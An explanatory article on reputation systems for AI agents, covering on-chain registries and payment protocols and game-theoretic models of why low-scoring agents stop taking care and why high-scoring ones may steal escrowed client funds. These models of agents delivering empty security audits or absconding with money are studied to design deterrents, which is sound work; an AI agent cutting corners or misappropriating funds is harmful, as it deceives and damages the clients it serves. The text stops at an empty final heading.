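# Reputation mechanisms for AI agents and the problem of exhausted trust

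## How reputation mechanisms work and why AI agents need them

A reputation mechanism collects reports about how a person or firm behaved in past dealings and turns them into a public score, which strangers use to decide whether to deal with them. Seller ratings on online marketplaces are a familiar example. Since 2025, developers have been building similar mechanisms for AI agents, software that acts and transacts for someone with little supervision. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and profits from it.

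Suppose a coding agent that maintains a small shop's website has written a new checkout page, and the shop's owner requires an outside security check before the page goes live. The agent has a budget of twenty dollars and finds an auditing agent in a public directory, but has never dealt with it before. The auditing agent can check the code properly, using computing time that its operator pays for, or it can skip the work and report "no flaws found". If the code is clean, the two reports look the same. If it isn't, the shop finds out weeks later, when a thief exploits a flaw.

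The coding agent is the counterparty here. It must decide whether to deal with the agent on offer, and it has little information about it. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) sets out a procedure in which a requesting agent finds candidates through registries or marketplaces and chooses among them by their capability descriptions and reputation records. The candidate's own operator writes the capability description, so the reputation record is the only part that other people have contributed.

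There is also little recourse afterwards. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* points out that nobody has settled whether the user, the platform, the model developer or the merchant should be responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing, and that card networks designed their dispute rules for purchases made at human speed.

### What agents buy and delegate in late 2026

Visa distinguishes two kinds of agent commerce. In the first, an agent shops for a person, and the payments look like ordinary online purchases. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) lists booking travel, comparing prices, negotiating terms and completing purchases among the tasks agents already do. In the second, one piece of software pays another, usually well under a dollar, for a data query or some computing power.

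The second sort has grown fast in number. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from the analytics company Chainalysis for x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services automatically. On Base, a blockchain incubated by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, software had made only about 1,500 x402 payments by the middle of 2025. A little over a year later, in the third quarter of 2026, the total had passed 138 million payments. Over 87% were for less than ten cents. Developers fund a wallet, and the agent uses it to buy live web data, help from a more capable model, or an automated check of code for security flaws, without a person approving each purchase.

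It is hard to tell how much of this activity comes from agents, because a simple script leaves the same trace on a blockchain as an agent. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted about 52.7 million dollars of x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left 25.6 million dollars. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like agent activity, or between 150,000 and 1.9 million dollars. The test treats varied prices as a mark of an agent, so it may miss agents that repeatedly buy one thing at one price, as Hodge acknowledges. Even so, the agent economy on these public payment systems is still small in dollar terms.

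Agents also hire people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a count of 303 bounties on a marketplace for human labour, 99 of which came through programmatic channels. The count covers only one platform at one moment, but it means that the party at risk from an unknown agent is sometimes a human worker.

A five-cent data query hardly needs a reputation system, since the buyer can try the seller, look at the answer and go elsewhere next time. A record of past conduct would be most useful for jobs like a security audit, where the buyer can't judge the quality on delivery and the damage from a bad audit doesn't depend on its price.

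### The parts of a mechanism

Every reputation mechanism needs an **identity** to which reports can attach: an account name, a cryptographic key, a company number. The **record** is the stored history of conduct under that identity. A scoring rule then computes the **score** from the record. One simple and widely used rule counts good marks $g$ and bad marks $b$ and sets

$$s = \frac{1+g}{2+g+b}.$$

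An auditing agent with nine good marks and one bad has a score of 10/12, or 0.83. An identity with no marks gets 1/2, the **entry score**. Designers can raise or lower it by changing the formula's constants. A low entry score puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, while a high one makes it easy to abandon an identity with a bad record and start again.

**Decay** is the rule by which old evidence loses weight. Suppose the mechanism multiplies both $g$ and $b$ by 0.9 at the end of every period, before it adds new marks. A mark then counts for about half after seven periods and about a tenth after twenty-two. As a side effect, the score of an agent that stops working drifts back towards 1/2, whatever it did before.

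Finally, counterparties use the score to make a decision. They may refuse everyone below a threshold, rank candidates and take the best, or accept a weak candidate at a lower price. Without this step, the score would have no consequences for the agent. Counterparties usually consider more than the score itself. Under the formula above, an agent with three good marks out of three has a score of 0.80, and so does an agent with 79 out of 98, although there is much more evidence about the second. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore describes a reputation by two numbers, its level $F$ and its maturity $M$, which is the amount of evidence behind the level. In the paper's model, the business an agent attracts, $v(F, M)$, rises with both.

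### From eBay to public registries

The first large online reputation mechanism was eBay's feedback system, which dates from 1996. After a sale, the buyer and seller rated each other positive, negative or neutral and left a short comment, and each user's running total appeared next to their name. Sellers learned to retaliate against negative feedback with negative feedback of their own, which deterred buyers from complaining, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. On the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, many users downloaded files but shared none, and there was no central company to keep reliable records. Kazaa, one of the largest networks, calculated each user's "participation level" on the user's own computer, and a modified version of the program soon reported the maximum for all its users. Researchers responded with schemes in which peers rate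 one another and the network pools the ratings.

Agent markets resemble the file-sharing case more than eBay. A marketplace company can suspend an account, keep its history and demand a verified bank account or business licence. Gatta and colleagues argue that an agent on an open network may have no such tie to an accountable person, and that its operator can easily abandon it and start another.

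The most prominent attempt to give such agents a shared record is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, put forward the first draft in August 2025. The fullest account of the version in use comes from Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. There are three registries:

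1. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token that points to a registration file. The file lists the agent's name, its services and the addresses at which other software can reach it. The token is transferable, so an operator can sell an identity along with its record.
2. The Reputation Registry stores feedback. An entry consists of a number, positive or negative, and two free labels for what the number measures, such as uptime or success rate. The software blocks entries from the agent's own owner and operators. A client can later revoke an entry, which flags it without deleting it, and anyone can attach a reply.
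3. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by someone who re-runs the job and forfeits a deposit if the check proves false.

Of the parts above, ERC-8004 supplies an identity and a record. Apart from basic aggregation, it leaves the scoring rule, the entry score, decay and the decision to whoever reads the data, and it doesn't fix a scale for the numbers. An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* used scores from 0 to 100 and required the agent to sign an authorisation before a client could rate it. That requirement lets an agent avoid ratings from clients it expects to complain. The deployed version drops it, so people the agent never served can also rate it.

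The registries for identity and reputation went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. By 13 May they held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of the Validation Registry on any of the three main networks by then. The standard was still a draft in July 2026, according to 0G Labs (2026), a company that has installed the registries on its own blockchain. The registration figures also overstate how much the standard is used. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one live service. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that agents on Ethereum rarely rate other agents. Most reviewers on all three networks showed signs of coordinated fakery.

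Two other protocols handle payments, which ERC-8004 does not cover. The first is x402, named after the long-unused web status code "402 Payment Required". A buyer's software requests a resource, and the server replies with code 402 and a price. The buyer then repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation. An intermediary called the facilitator verifies the authorisation and settles the payment on the blockchain. Coinbase introduced the protocol in May 2025 and has since handed it over to a foundation with 40 member organisations, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. The Linux Foundation (2026) declared that foundation operational on 14 July 2026. A client can optionally attach proof of an x402 payment to its feedback as evidence that it was a customer.

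Paying up front works poorly for a job like the audit, and *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an escrow instead. The client creates a job, names a provider and an evaluator, and locks up the fee. The provider submits a reference to the finished work. After that, only the evaluator can approve the job, which releases the fee, or reject it, which refunds the client. If the job is neither approved nor rejected by a deadline, the client gets the money back. The proposal dates from February 2026 and was still a draft in late November.

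Crapis and colleagues recommend feeding each job's outcome into ERC-8004. A completed job would count as a good mark for the provider, and a rejected one as a bad or neutral mark depending on the reason. An add-on contract can also draw on ERC-8004 to stop a client from assigning a job to any provider below a chosen score.

Escrow protects the coding agent against an auditor that takes the fee and delivers nothing. It protects much less against an empty report, because the evaluator has to tell a careful audit from a careless one on the day it arrives, and may be no better at this than the client. If the client acts as its own evaluator, as the proposal allows, the auditor also runs a risk, because the client can read the report and then reject it.

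### Informing and deterring

A reputation score can help in two different ways. If the auditing agent can't find the flaws because its model is too weak, the score helps by informing counterparties about its ability, which economists call signalling. If the agent can find them but is unwilling to use the computing time, the score helps by penalizing carelessness, which economists call sanctioning.

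Signalling works even on an agent that takes no account of its future. A bad auditor collects bad marks, and counterparties avoid it. Sanctioning works only if whoever controls the agent's conduct expects to gain or lose by the next mark. A mechanism can succeed at one job and fail at the other, and the design that suits one may not suit the other. If ability is stable, every old observation is still informative and a long memory is best. But a long memory also dilutes each new mark. After 99 good marks a single bad one moves a plain average from 1 to 0.99, which tells counterparties almost everything they need about the agent's usual ability and gives the agent very little reason to be careful today. (Ability is not always stable, of course. An operator can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the name.)

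### The prisoner's dilemma and the value of a future

Game theory offers a simple account of when sanctioning works. Suppose two agents audit each other's code once. Careful work adds 1 to the payoff of the agent that receives it and subtracts $c$ from the payoff of the agent that does it, with $c$ between 0 and 1. Careless work changes neither payoff. The table gives the first agent's payoff.

| | The other is careful | The other is careless |
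|---|---|---|
| Careful | $1-c$ | $-c$ |
| Careless | $1$ | $0$ |

Carelessness saves an agent $c$ whatever the other agent does. So both are careless and both get 0, although each would have got $1-c$ if both had taken care. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single swap, mutual carelessness is the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

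If two agents expect to meet repeatedly, each can base how careful it is tomorrow on how careful the other is today, and cooperation can also become an equilibrium. In a large market, though, the auditor may never see the same client twice. A public record replaces these repeated meetings by letting the next client turn the auditor away for what it did to the last one.

A small model makes this exact. Each period, a counterparty decides whether to hire the agent. A hired agent gets a payoff of 1 if it works carelessly and $1 - c$ if it works carefully, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. The agent survives to the next period with probability $\delta$ (delta), which is below 1 because operators retire agents, replace them and go out of business. At $\delta = 0.9$, an agent lasts ten periods on average. Counterparties gain from careful work and lose from careless work. They hire an agent with a clean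 record and never again hire one with a bad mark.

Here $\delta$ also serves as the discount factor, the number by which a player multiplies income one period away in order to compare it with income now. An agent that always works carefully earns $1-c$ in every period it survives. Its continuation value, the discounted future income it expects from its present score, is therefore

$$V = \delta(1-c) + \delta^2(1-c) + \dots = \frac{\delta(1-c)}{1-\delta}.$$

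One careless job saves $c$ today and, if it leads to a bad mark, forfeits the continuation value $V$. Being careful is worthwhile as long as $c \le V$, which simplifies to $c \le \delta$. If $c = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.9$, then $V$ is 5.4, and no sensible operator would risk that to save 0.4. If $\delta$ is instead 0.3, $V$ is about 0.26, and the agent does better to save the 0.4 and send the empty report.

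Clients don't catch every careless job. If only a share $q$ of careless jobs leads to a bad mark, the condition becomes $c \le qV$. In the long-lived case, this holds as long as clients detect at least about one careless job in thirteen. Much of the appeal of reputation for agents is that it can deter carelessness even when clients miss most of it, provided the future is worth enough to the agent.

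A registry makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because careful work is only one of the possible equilibria, even when the agent is patient. If counterparties expect every agent to be careless whatever its record, they hire nobody, and an agent that did get a job would have no reason to do it well.

The gap between $V_H$, the value of continuing with the present score, and $V_L$, the value of continuing after a bad mark, deters an agent from misconduct. The agent takes care if $c \le q(V_H - V_L)$. The harsh rule simplifies this condition by setting $V_L$ to zero. Forgiving counterparties raise $V_L$, and so does any easy way to return under a new name. Gatta and colleagues include in their model a direct cost of returning to business after misconduct, which widens the gap again.

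## Exhausted trust: why an agent with a low score may stop caring

Suppose the auditing agent has two good marks and ten bad ones. Under the simple formula its score is 3/14, or 0.21, and clients in its market hire nobody below 0.7. If a client who ignores scores sends it a job, a careful report would raise the score to 0.27 and an empty one would lower it to 0.20. Neither changes who will hire the agent next. To get back to 0.7, it needs 23 good marks in a row.

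The agent's operator could try to earn the 23 missing good marks by auditing code for free. Suppose each free audit costs 0.4 and always earns a good mark, and the agent survives from one period to the next with probability 0.9. It has a 9% chance of lasting 23 periods. The discounted cost of the plan is about 3.6, and the discounted profit from regular work afterwards is about 0.5, so the operator does better to give up. If the agent were only eight marks short, the plan would cost 2.3 and return 2.6, but at nine marks short it would lose money. For an agent with two good marks, the plan stops being profitable when it gets its fourth bad mark.

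### A test for exhaustion

An agent's trust is exhausted when its score is so low that the gap in continuation value no longer covers the cost of care:

$$V_{\text{careful}} - V_{\text{careless}} < c.$$

The two values are what the agent can expect if it works carefully today and if it works carelessly, under whatever scoring rule its clients use. The agent may be able to do good work, but its operator has no financial reason to pay for it.

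The nearest established term to "exhausted trust" is "reputation trap". *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) uses it for an equilibrium of a whole market, in which agents with good records work to keep them and agents with bad records rationally don't try to recover. *Reputation Traps* (Wittek, 2022) uses it differently, for organisations in which gossip and the pursuit of status undermine cooperation among colleagues.

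A ban stops an agent from trading on a platform under its current name. An exhausted agent can still take work there from anyone who doesn't check scores, or who checks them and is tempted by a low price, and it has no reason to do that work well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes restrictions short of a ban for agents with little trust, namely caps on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight. An agent under a cap keeps working and receiving ratings, so it may still have a reason to be careful, although the cap also reduces what it earns.

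The paper also separates reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, which it defines as a private threshold each client sets for each kind of task. Under that definition, an agent can exhaust its trust in one market but not in another. The auditor with a score of 0.21 has no prospects in security work, but it might still find buyers for weather data at a cent a query, which would give it a reason to provide accurate data.

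A new agent may have as little work as an exhausted one, but two good marks lift it from the entry score of 1/2 to 3/4, above the clients' threshold. Two free audits, which cost the agent 0.4 each, are a small investment if it expects to last ten periods. Since this is so much less than 23, the operator of an exhausted agent will be tempted to start again under a new name. But Gatta and colleagues point out that recovery can stay expensive even where a new identity costs almost nothing, because the agent still has to rebuild demand.

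### What removes the reason for care

One possible cause is that the score can't fall any further. Take a translation agent with a score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 100. If it garbles a contract, its score is still 0. This removes the penalty for careless work, but not necessarily the reward for careful work. If two good translations would bring in the first clients, the agent still has something to gain. Its trust is exhausted only when improvement is also too slow or too uncertain to be worth the cost. Gatta and colleagues get a related result in a model where misconduct means running off with clients' money: if honest fees are high enough compared with what an agent can steal, it is the agents with little business that gain by stealing. (If fees are low, the temptation is greatest for agents with good records, which is a separate problem.)

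Another reason is that nobody may be rating the agent's work. A data agent may sell thousands of answers to scripts that never leave feedback. Its score stays the same whether the answers are right or wrong, so an agent with a bad record can't raise its score by improving, just as one with a good record isn't penalized for carelessness. Where people do share news about agents, they may be biased against those with bad records. Wittek describes research by the sociologist Ronald Burt, who found that managers, staff officers and investment bankers tended to tell each other only what fitted the opinion they thought the listener already held. That habit would slow the spread of news that a badly regarded supplier has improved.

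An agent may also be about to be shut down. Suppose an operator plans to retire a booking agent at the end of the month and move its customers to a newer product. Any mark the agent receives in its last week has no effect on future income, so the operator loses nothing by cutting its computing budget. This can happen at any score, but a low score makes it more likely because operators retire low-earning agents first.

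Finally, the agent or its operator may have no assets left to lose. Shavell (1986) analysed this problem in law in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full the damages a court finds it liable for. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability just like one that leads to $30,000, because they lose everything in both cases.

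Suppose a payments agent has a 2% chance of making an error that costs its client $100,000, and a $500 check would halve that chance. The check prevents $1,000 of expected losses, so it is worth making. But if the company operating the agent has only $30,000 in assets, the check reduces the company's own expected loss by just 1% of $30,000, or $300, so the company skips it. Shavell proved more generally that when injurers must pay for any harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care at all, and above that point care rises with assets.

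The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where injurers pay only if they failed to take proper precautions. The company would make the $500 check because doing so frees it from an expected liability of $600 (2% of $30,000). With assets below $25,000, it would skip the check under this rule too.

A reputation mechanism, like a court, can impose only a limited penalty. By refusing to deal with an agent, clients can take away at most the continuation value of its score, however much harm it has done. If that value is $200, an operator who considers only reputation will treat a $100,000 loss to a client as a loss of $200.

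Shavell discusses several remedies and finds a weakness in each. Compulsory liability insurance restores the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe precautions and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, a fully insured party has no reason to take precautions. A minimum asset requirement excludes people who could pay for the losses they will probably cause but not for the worst loss they might cause. Extending liability to a third party, such as an employer, helps insofar as that party has assets and can control what the injurer does. For a software agent, the operator is an obvious candidate, provided it can be identified.

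### Levine's model

Levine's paper is about visibility, the probability that an agent's conduct becomes known even when nobody chose to deal with it. If few people want to do business with an agent, few will find out that it has improved. Levine asked when this alone is enough to make an agent stop trying, even though it would work carefully if it had a good record.

The model has one long-lived agent and a series of clients, each of whom is around for a single period. A period goes as follows:

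1. Everyone sees a public signal about the agent's conduct in the previous period. The signal is good, bad or missing.
2. The agent decides whether to take care, at a cost $c$ between 0 and 1. At the same time, the client decides whether to hire it. Neither knows what the other has chosen.
3. The agent receives 1 if the client hires it, and pays $c$ if it took care, whether or not it had a client. A client who stays away gets 0. A client who hires gains a fixed amount $W$ if the agent took care and loses 1 if it didn't.
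4. With probability $\delta$ the agent continues to the next period. Otherwise a new agent takes its place and inherits its latest signal, and clients can't tell that anything has changed.

An agent can pay for care when it has no client, because some of the costs of good work come before the order. For example, an auditing agent's operator may have to reserve computing capacity, subscribe to a database of newly discovered flaws, or pay for access to a stronger model before it knows whether anyone will buy an audit that day.

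There are three **types** of agent, and clients can't tell them apart. The good type always takes care and the bad type never does. In software, the good type could be an operator that runs every check as a fixed policy, and the bad type could be an agent whose model is too weak for the job. The normal type weighs costs against future income. The agent behind a given name keeps its type for a long time but occasionally changes to another.

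If the client hired the agent, the **signal** truthfully shows the next client whether the agent took care. If the client did not hire the agent, the next client sees the truth only with probability $\pi$ (pi), called the visibility, and otherwise sees nothing.

After a good signal, a client should hire the agent, because it is either a good type or a normal type that takes care when it expects work. After a bad signal, the client should stay away, because the agent is either a bad type or a normal type that doesn't take care when it expects no work. The client should also stay away when the signal is missing. A signal is missing only if the previous client stayed away, and that client would have done so only after seeing a bad signal or a missing one. The same is true of the client before that, so a missing signal is evidence of earlier bad conduct.

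Levine's *Supplement to "The Reputation Trap"* (2021) shows that, given these clients, the normal type's decision to take care depends on the gap between the continuation values of a good and a bad signal. In the units used here, an agent that expects to have a client takes care if the gap is larger than the cost of care, $c$. An agent that expects no client takes care only if the gap is larger than $c/\pi$, because its effort shows up in the next signal with only probability $\pi$. If $\pi$ is 0.1, the gap has to be ten times as large.

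### The three cases

There is a fairly simple way to see where the threshold for recovery lies. Take an agent with a bad signal that decides to take care in every period regardless. Let $P$ be the probability that it lives to benefit from a good signal. In one period, it survives and gets a good signal with probability $\delta\pi$, or survives with no good signal and faces the same problem again with probability $\delta(1-\pi)$. So $P = \delta\pi + \delta(1-\pi)P$, which gives

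$$P = \frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta+\delta\pi}.$$

This agent pays $c$ in every period of its life, which lasts $1/(1-\delta)$ periods on average, so its expected cost is $c/(1-\delta)$. It earns 1 in every period after it recovers. The chance of survival is the same at every age, so if it recovers, it can expect to live another $1/(1-\delta)$ periods. Its expected income is therefore $P/(1-\delta)$, and trying to recover is worthwhile if $c < P$.

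The same calculation applies to an agent with a good signal, but with visibility $\pi = 1$, because its client will reveal what it did. $P$ then equals $\delta$, so keeping a good record is worthwhile if $c < \delta$, as in the simpler model above.

Levine's theorem has three cases, which follow from these two thresholds. They hold when types are persistent enough.

If $c > \delta$, there is only one equilibrium. In it, normal agents never take care, with or without a good record. Good types do, and clients hire only after a good signal.

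If $c < \delta\pi/(1-\delta+\delta\pi)$, normal agents always take care. A normal agent that has inherited a bad signal works carefully without clients until somebody notices. Clients still rightly refuse anyone with a bad signal, because such a signal now nearly always comes from a bad type.

In between, when

$$\frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta+\delta\pi} < c < \delta,$$

there is a reputation trap. A normal agent with a good signal takes care, keeps its clients and earns $1-c$ per period. A normal agent with a bad or missing signal takes no care, has no clients and earns nothing. The two agents have the same abilities, costs and patience. They differ only in what happened under their names at some point in the past.

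An agent can fall into this trap without anyone choosing to behave badly. Suppose an operator launches an auditing agent on a weak model and it gets bad marks. A year later the operator switches to a much better model but keeps the agent's name, and with it the score. The new version could do good audits, and clients would gain by hiring it if they knew it would take care. But the score puts clients off, so the operator doesn't pay for the extra computing time that good audits need. The bad score is then accurate again, now because the agent lacks computing time, not because its model is weak.

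### A worked example

Let $\delta = 0.9$ again, and let $\pi = 0.1$, so that outsiders notice the agent's unhired conduct in one period out of ten. The lower threshold is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.474, and the upper one is 0.9. The trap exists for any cost of care between these thresholds.

When $c = 0.6$, an agent with a good signal has a continuation value of 3.6 if it keeps its record and zero if it loses it, so spending 0.6 to keep the record is worthwhile. If an agent with a bad signal always takes care, it expects to spend 6 over its lifetime. It has a 47% chance of recovering in time and expects about 4.7 periods of paid work, so it would lose about 1.3 by taking care.

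The trap disappears once visibility, $\pi$, exceeds 1/6, because the lower threshold rises above 0.6. The excluded agent then takes care even without clients, and if it survives long enough, somebody will notice that it does.

The trap also depends on patience. If $c$ stays at 0.6 and $\pi$ at 0.1, the trap exists for any $\delta$ between 0.6 and about 0.94, or average lifetimes between 2.5 and 16 periods. Agents with shorter lives don't take care even with a good record, while agents with longer lives find it worthwhile to recover.

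So far this only establishes that the trap is an equilibrium. Earlier papers had already found equilibria of this kind, but in their models the trap was one of several possibilities, along with the familiar outcome where nobody takes care and nobody hires. Levine's new result is that for some costs the trap is the only equilibrium. This holds if, within the range of the trap, $c$ also exceeds

$$\frac{\delta}{1+\delta(1-\pi)}.$$

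In the example, this value is 0.497. Between 0.474 and 0.497, the trap is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises, but there can be others in which agents and clients do.

This result depends on two types of agent. Some agents always take care, which gives clients a reason to hire after a good signal and rules out the outcome where nobody ever hires. Others never take care, so bad signals keep appearing, and every normal agent that inherits one has to decide whether recovery is worth the effort. In a model without these bad types, the market could go on assuming that normal agents would work to recover after a bad signal, because nobody would ever be in a position to test that assumption.

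The table gives the ranges for $\delta = 0.9$.

| Visibility $\pi$ | Costs at which the trap exists | Costs at which it is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 to 0.9 | 0.476 to 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.310 to 0.9 | 0.485 to 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 to 0.9 | 0.497 to 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.692 to 0.9 | 0.692 to 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 to 0.9 | 0.818 to 0.9 |

### Exclusion removes the evidence

Each client in the trap acts sensibly when it sees a bad signal or none, expects careless work, and goes elsewhere. But clients learn about an agent mainly by hiring it, so each refusal deprives the next client of information. The client who takes the risk bears the loss from a bad hire, while everyone who comes later would benefit from the information, so no single client has much reason to take that risk.

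The information that does get out makes things worse. In the trap, a normal agent without clients takes no care, so outsiders who happen to observe it truthfully report carelessness. Someone who compared scores with conduct in such a market would find that low scores predict bad work very well, and might conclude that the mechanism was working as intended. But the comparison can't show how the same agents would behave if they expected to have clients, which a client would need to know before giving one a chance.

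If an agent has to prepare before an order arrives, a surprise job wouldn't show what a low-scoring agent can do either. An agent that expects no clients won't have prepared, so the job would add another bad mark. The agent has to know beforehand that somebody will hire or observe it, which is one reason to announce trial jobs in advance. Giving the agent a fresh start after a fixed time would also let it recover.

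Language-model agents can produce this kind of exclusion by themselves. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes experiments on groups of such agents with and without a reputation system called RepuNet. The agents started with no connections. With RepuNet, cooperative agents formed dense clusters and isolated those with low reputations. In one scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, and more of it was about agents with higher reputations. An isolated agent in such a group has few partners to observe it and others seldom mention it, so its visibility is probably low. Some of the isolated agents may have been defectors that would have behaved badly even if others had dealt with them, in which case isolating them was the right response.

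### How far the assumptions hold

The most important assumption for software agents is the timing. In Levine's model, the agent must decide whether to take care before it knows whether it has a client. Levine notes that if the agent sees the client's decision first, there can be no trap. When the cost of care is in the range where the trap can otherwise occur, an agent that has a client takes care, because a good signal is worth more than the cost. If clients believe that an agent with a bad signal is very likely a normal type, they should therefore hire it and expect good work. The trap can't last in that case, because it depends on clients staying away.

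Much of what agents sell fits this second timing, because the agent spends computing time on an answer only after a request arrives. With such costs, a low score need not destroy the incentive to take care, as long as somebody is willing to hire the agent. The trap applies better to costs that an operator has to pay in advance, such as a better model or proper security. An auditing agent has both kinds of costs.

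Even with the second timing, clients must think it likely enough that the agent is a normal type. In the model, a client hires only if the probability of careful work is above $1/(1+W)$, where $W$ is the client's gain from careful work and its loss from careless work is 1. If a client gains a quarter as much from a good audit as it loses from a bad one, then $W = 0.25$ and the client needs to be 80% sure the work will be careful. In a market where most agents with bad scores are incompetent, clients won't be that sure, so a capable agent with a bad score stays excluded under either timing.

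Levine also considers the opposite case, where clients can see whether an agent has taken care before they hire it. The normal type then always takes care, and reputation is unnecessary. That would hold for an agent whose work a client can easily check on the spot.

The model also assumes that hiring reveals an agent's conduct perfectly. Levine relaxes this by supposing that a client who "stays away" makes one purchase and a client who "hires" makes many. Each purchase has an independent chance $\pi$ of revealing what the agent did. With $\pi = 0.1$, 44 purchases have a 99% chance of revealing it. Levine shows that the unique trap remains if the number of purchases is large enough. This setup seems reasonable for a data service that answers thousands of queries a day.

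This model fits a security audit less well, because the flaw may come to light months later or never. When evidence of careless work emerges slowly even after hiring, other models predict nearly the opposite of a trap. Levine cites several in which agents with good records exploit them by cutting back on effort, while agents with bad records work hard to rebuild theirs. In these models, the danger comes from agents with high scores.

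Clients in the model see only the latest signal, so a single good one fully restores an agent's reputation. Most real records are longer. The auditor at the start of this section needed 23 good marks, which would take about 230 periods to collect if outsiders noticed its work in only one period in ten. In this respect the model understates how hard recovery is. But a long record can also help. If an agent has 200 good marks and then a run of bad ones from a faulty update, clients can see that something changed, which Levine's clients can't, and may be willing to try the agent again once the operator has fixed the fault.

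The theorem also holds only if types change rarely. The highest rate of change it allows is proportional to $\pi^2(1-\pi)$, which is 0.009 at a visibility of 0.1 and 0.125 at 0.5. So the less visible an agent is, the more persistent its type has to be, and the top row of the table applies only to extremely persistent types. It isn't clear that software agents meet this condition. If operators swap the underlying models every few months, an old bad mark is weak evidence of an agent's present ability, and a client might sensibly ignore it. But if the agent earned the bad mark because its operator habitually skimps on checks, a new model won't change that, and the type may last as long as the company does.

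Levine also rules out coordination by date. An agent that nobody has dealt with for a very long time has probably turned back into a normal type. Clients and the agent could then all expect that on a certain day the agent will take care and a client will hire it, and this expectation would be self-fulfilling. Levine considers this implausible because everyone would have to agree on the exact timing of events in the distant past. That objection is weaker on a public blockchain, where the registry dates every entry and anyone can look up when an agent's last bad mark arrived.

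### Sellers on eBay after a bad mark

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed a panel of eBay sellers. A seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week after it. Over ten weeks, the first rate would raise sales by 63% and the second would cut them by 57%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales.

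This is roughly what one would expect if a first bad mark uses up much of what a seller has to lose. When further marks do little damage, the gap between $V_{\text{careful}}$ and $V_{\text{careless}}$ narrows, and the seller has less reason to pack parcels properly and answer complaints. But later marks might also come faster for other reasons. A problem with a supplier might lead to several complaints in a row, and buyers may find it easier to leave a negative rating after someone else has.

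Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Again, the causation could run in either direction. Some sellers may have stopped making an effort because they had decided to leave and the next rating no longer mattered to them. Others may have left because bad service had driven their customers away.

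These sellers were not in Levine's trap. Their sales fell after a negative rating but didn't stop, so buyers continued to observe and rate them, and a seller who improved had a good chance of being noticed. The figures therefore support the idea that a bad mark weakens the penalty for the next one. They provide much less evidence about whether sellers whom everybody avoids give up on recovery, since such sellers have hardly any sales to study.

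## Why an agent with a good record may still cheat

An agent with a high score has the most future income to lose by cheating, but its clients also trust it with the most money. Suppose a purchasing agent buys computing time, data and software licences for small companies. Its clients send it $100,000 a month in advance, and its operator keeps 5% as a fee. At any moment the agent holds about half of the month's money, because it has already paid the rest to suppliers. The operator can keep earning $5,000 a month or disappear with $50,000.

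Gatta and colleagues model this choice. The volume of business per period, $v(F,M)$, again depends on the record's score $F$ and its maturity $M$, both measured from 0 to 1. The volume is zero if either is zero, and an increase in the score adds more business when the record is longer.

In each period the agent either works honestly or steals. An honest agent earns a fee $f$ on every dollar of volume. It also chooses a quality of work $q$ between 0 and 1, which costs $c(q)$. Its score then moves to

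$$F' = (1-\lambda)F + \lambda\, s(q),$$

where $s(q)$ is the rating that work of this quality receives and $\lambda$ (lambda) is the weight of new ratings. Maturity moves in a similar way, with its own weight $\rho$ (rho), towards a measure of the agent's current activity.

A thief takes a share $\theta$ of the volume, pays a fixed cost $\kappa_R$ to get back into business, and continues with a worse record, $R(F,M)$. The market may also require a stake equal to a share $\kappa_S$ of the volume. A thief loses the stake. An honest agent keeps it, but each staked dollar costs the agent $a$ per period in forgone earnings.

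### The temptation function

Let $V(F,M)$ be the discounted income an agent can expect from a record if it makes the best choice in every period. Let $T(F,M,q)$ be its next record after honest work, and $\delta$ the discount factor, which the paper writes as $\beta$. The temptation to steal is the value of stealing now minus the value of working honestly now:

$$\Delta(F,M) = (\theta-\kappa_S-f)\,v + a\kappa_S v - \kappa_R + \delta V(R(F,M)) - \max_q\big[\delta V(T(F,M,q)) - c(q)\big].$$

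The agent steals if this is positive. The terms are:

- $(\theta-\kappa_S-f)\,v$ is the stolen money, minus the lost stake and the fee the agent would have earned this period.
- $a\kappa_S v$ is the cost of locking up a stake, which only the honest agent bears.
- $\kappa_R$ is the cost of returning to business.
- $\delta V(R(F,M))$ is what the agent can still expect to earn after the theft.
- The last term is what it can expect from staying honest, after paying for the quality of work that suits it best.

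A better record increases $v$, and so the amount the agent can steal. It also increases the last term, because an agent with a better record can expect more business if it stays honest. A better record can therefore make cheating either more or less attractive. The last term also includes the value of being able to steal later, so an operator may behave well this month only because it expects to hold more money next year.

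### When temptation grows with reputation

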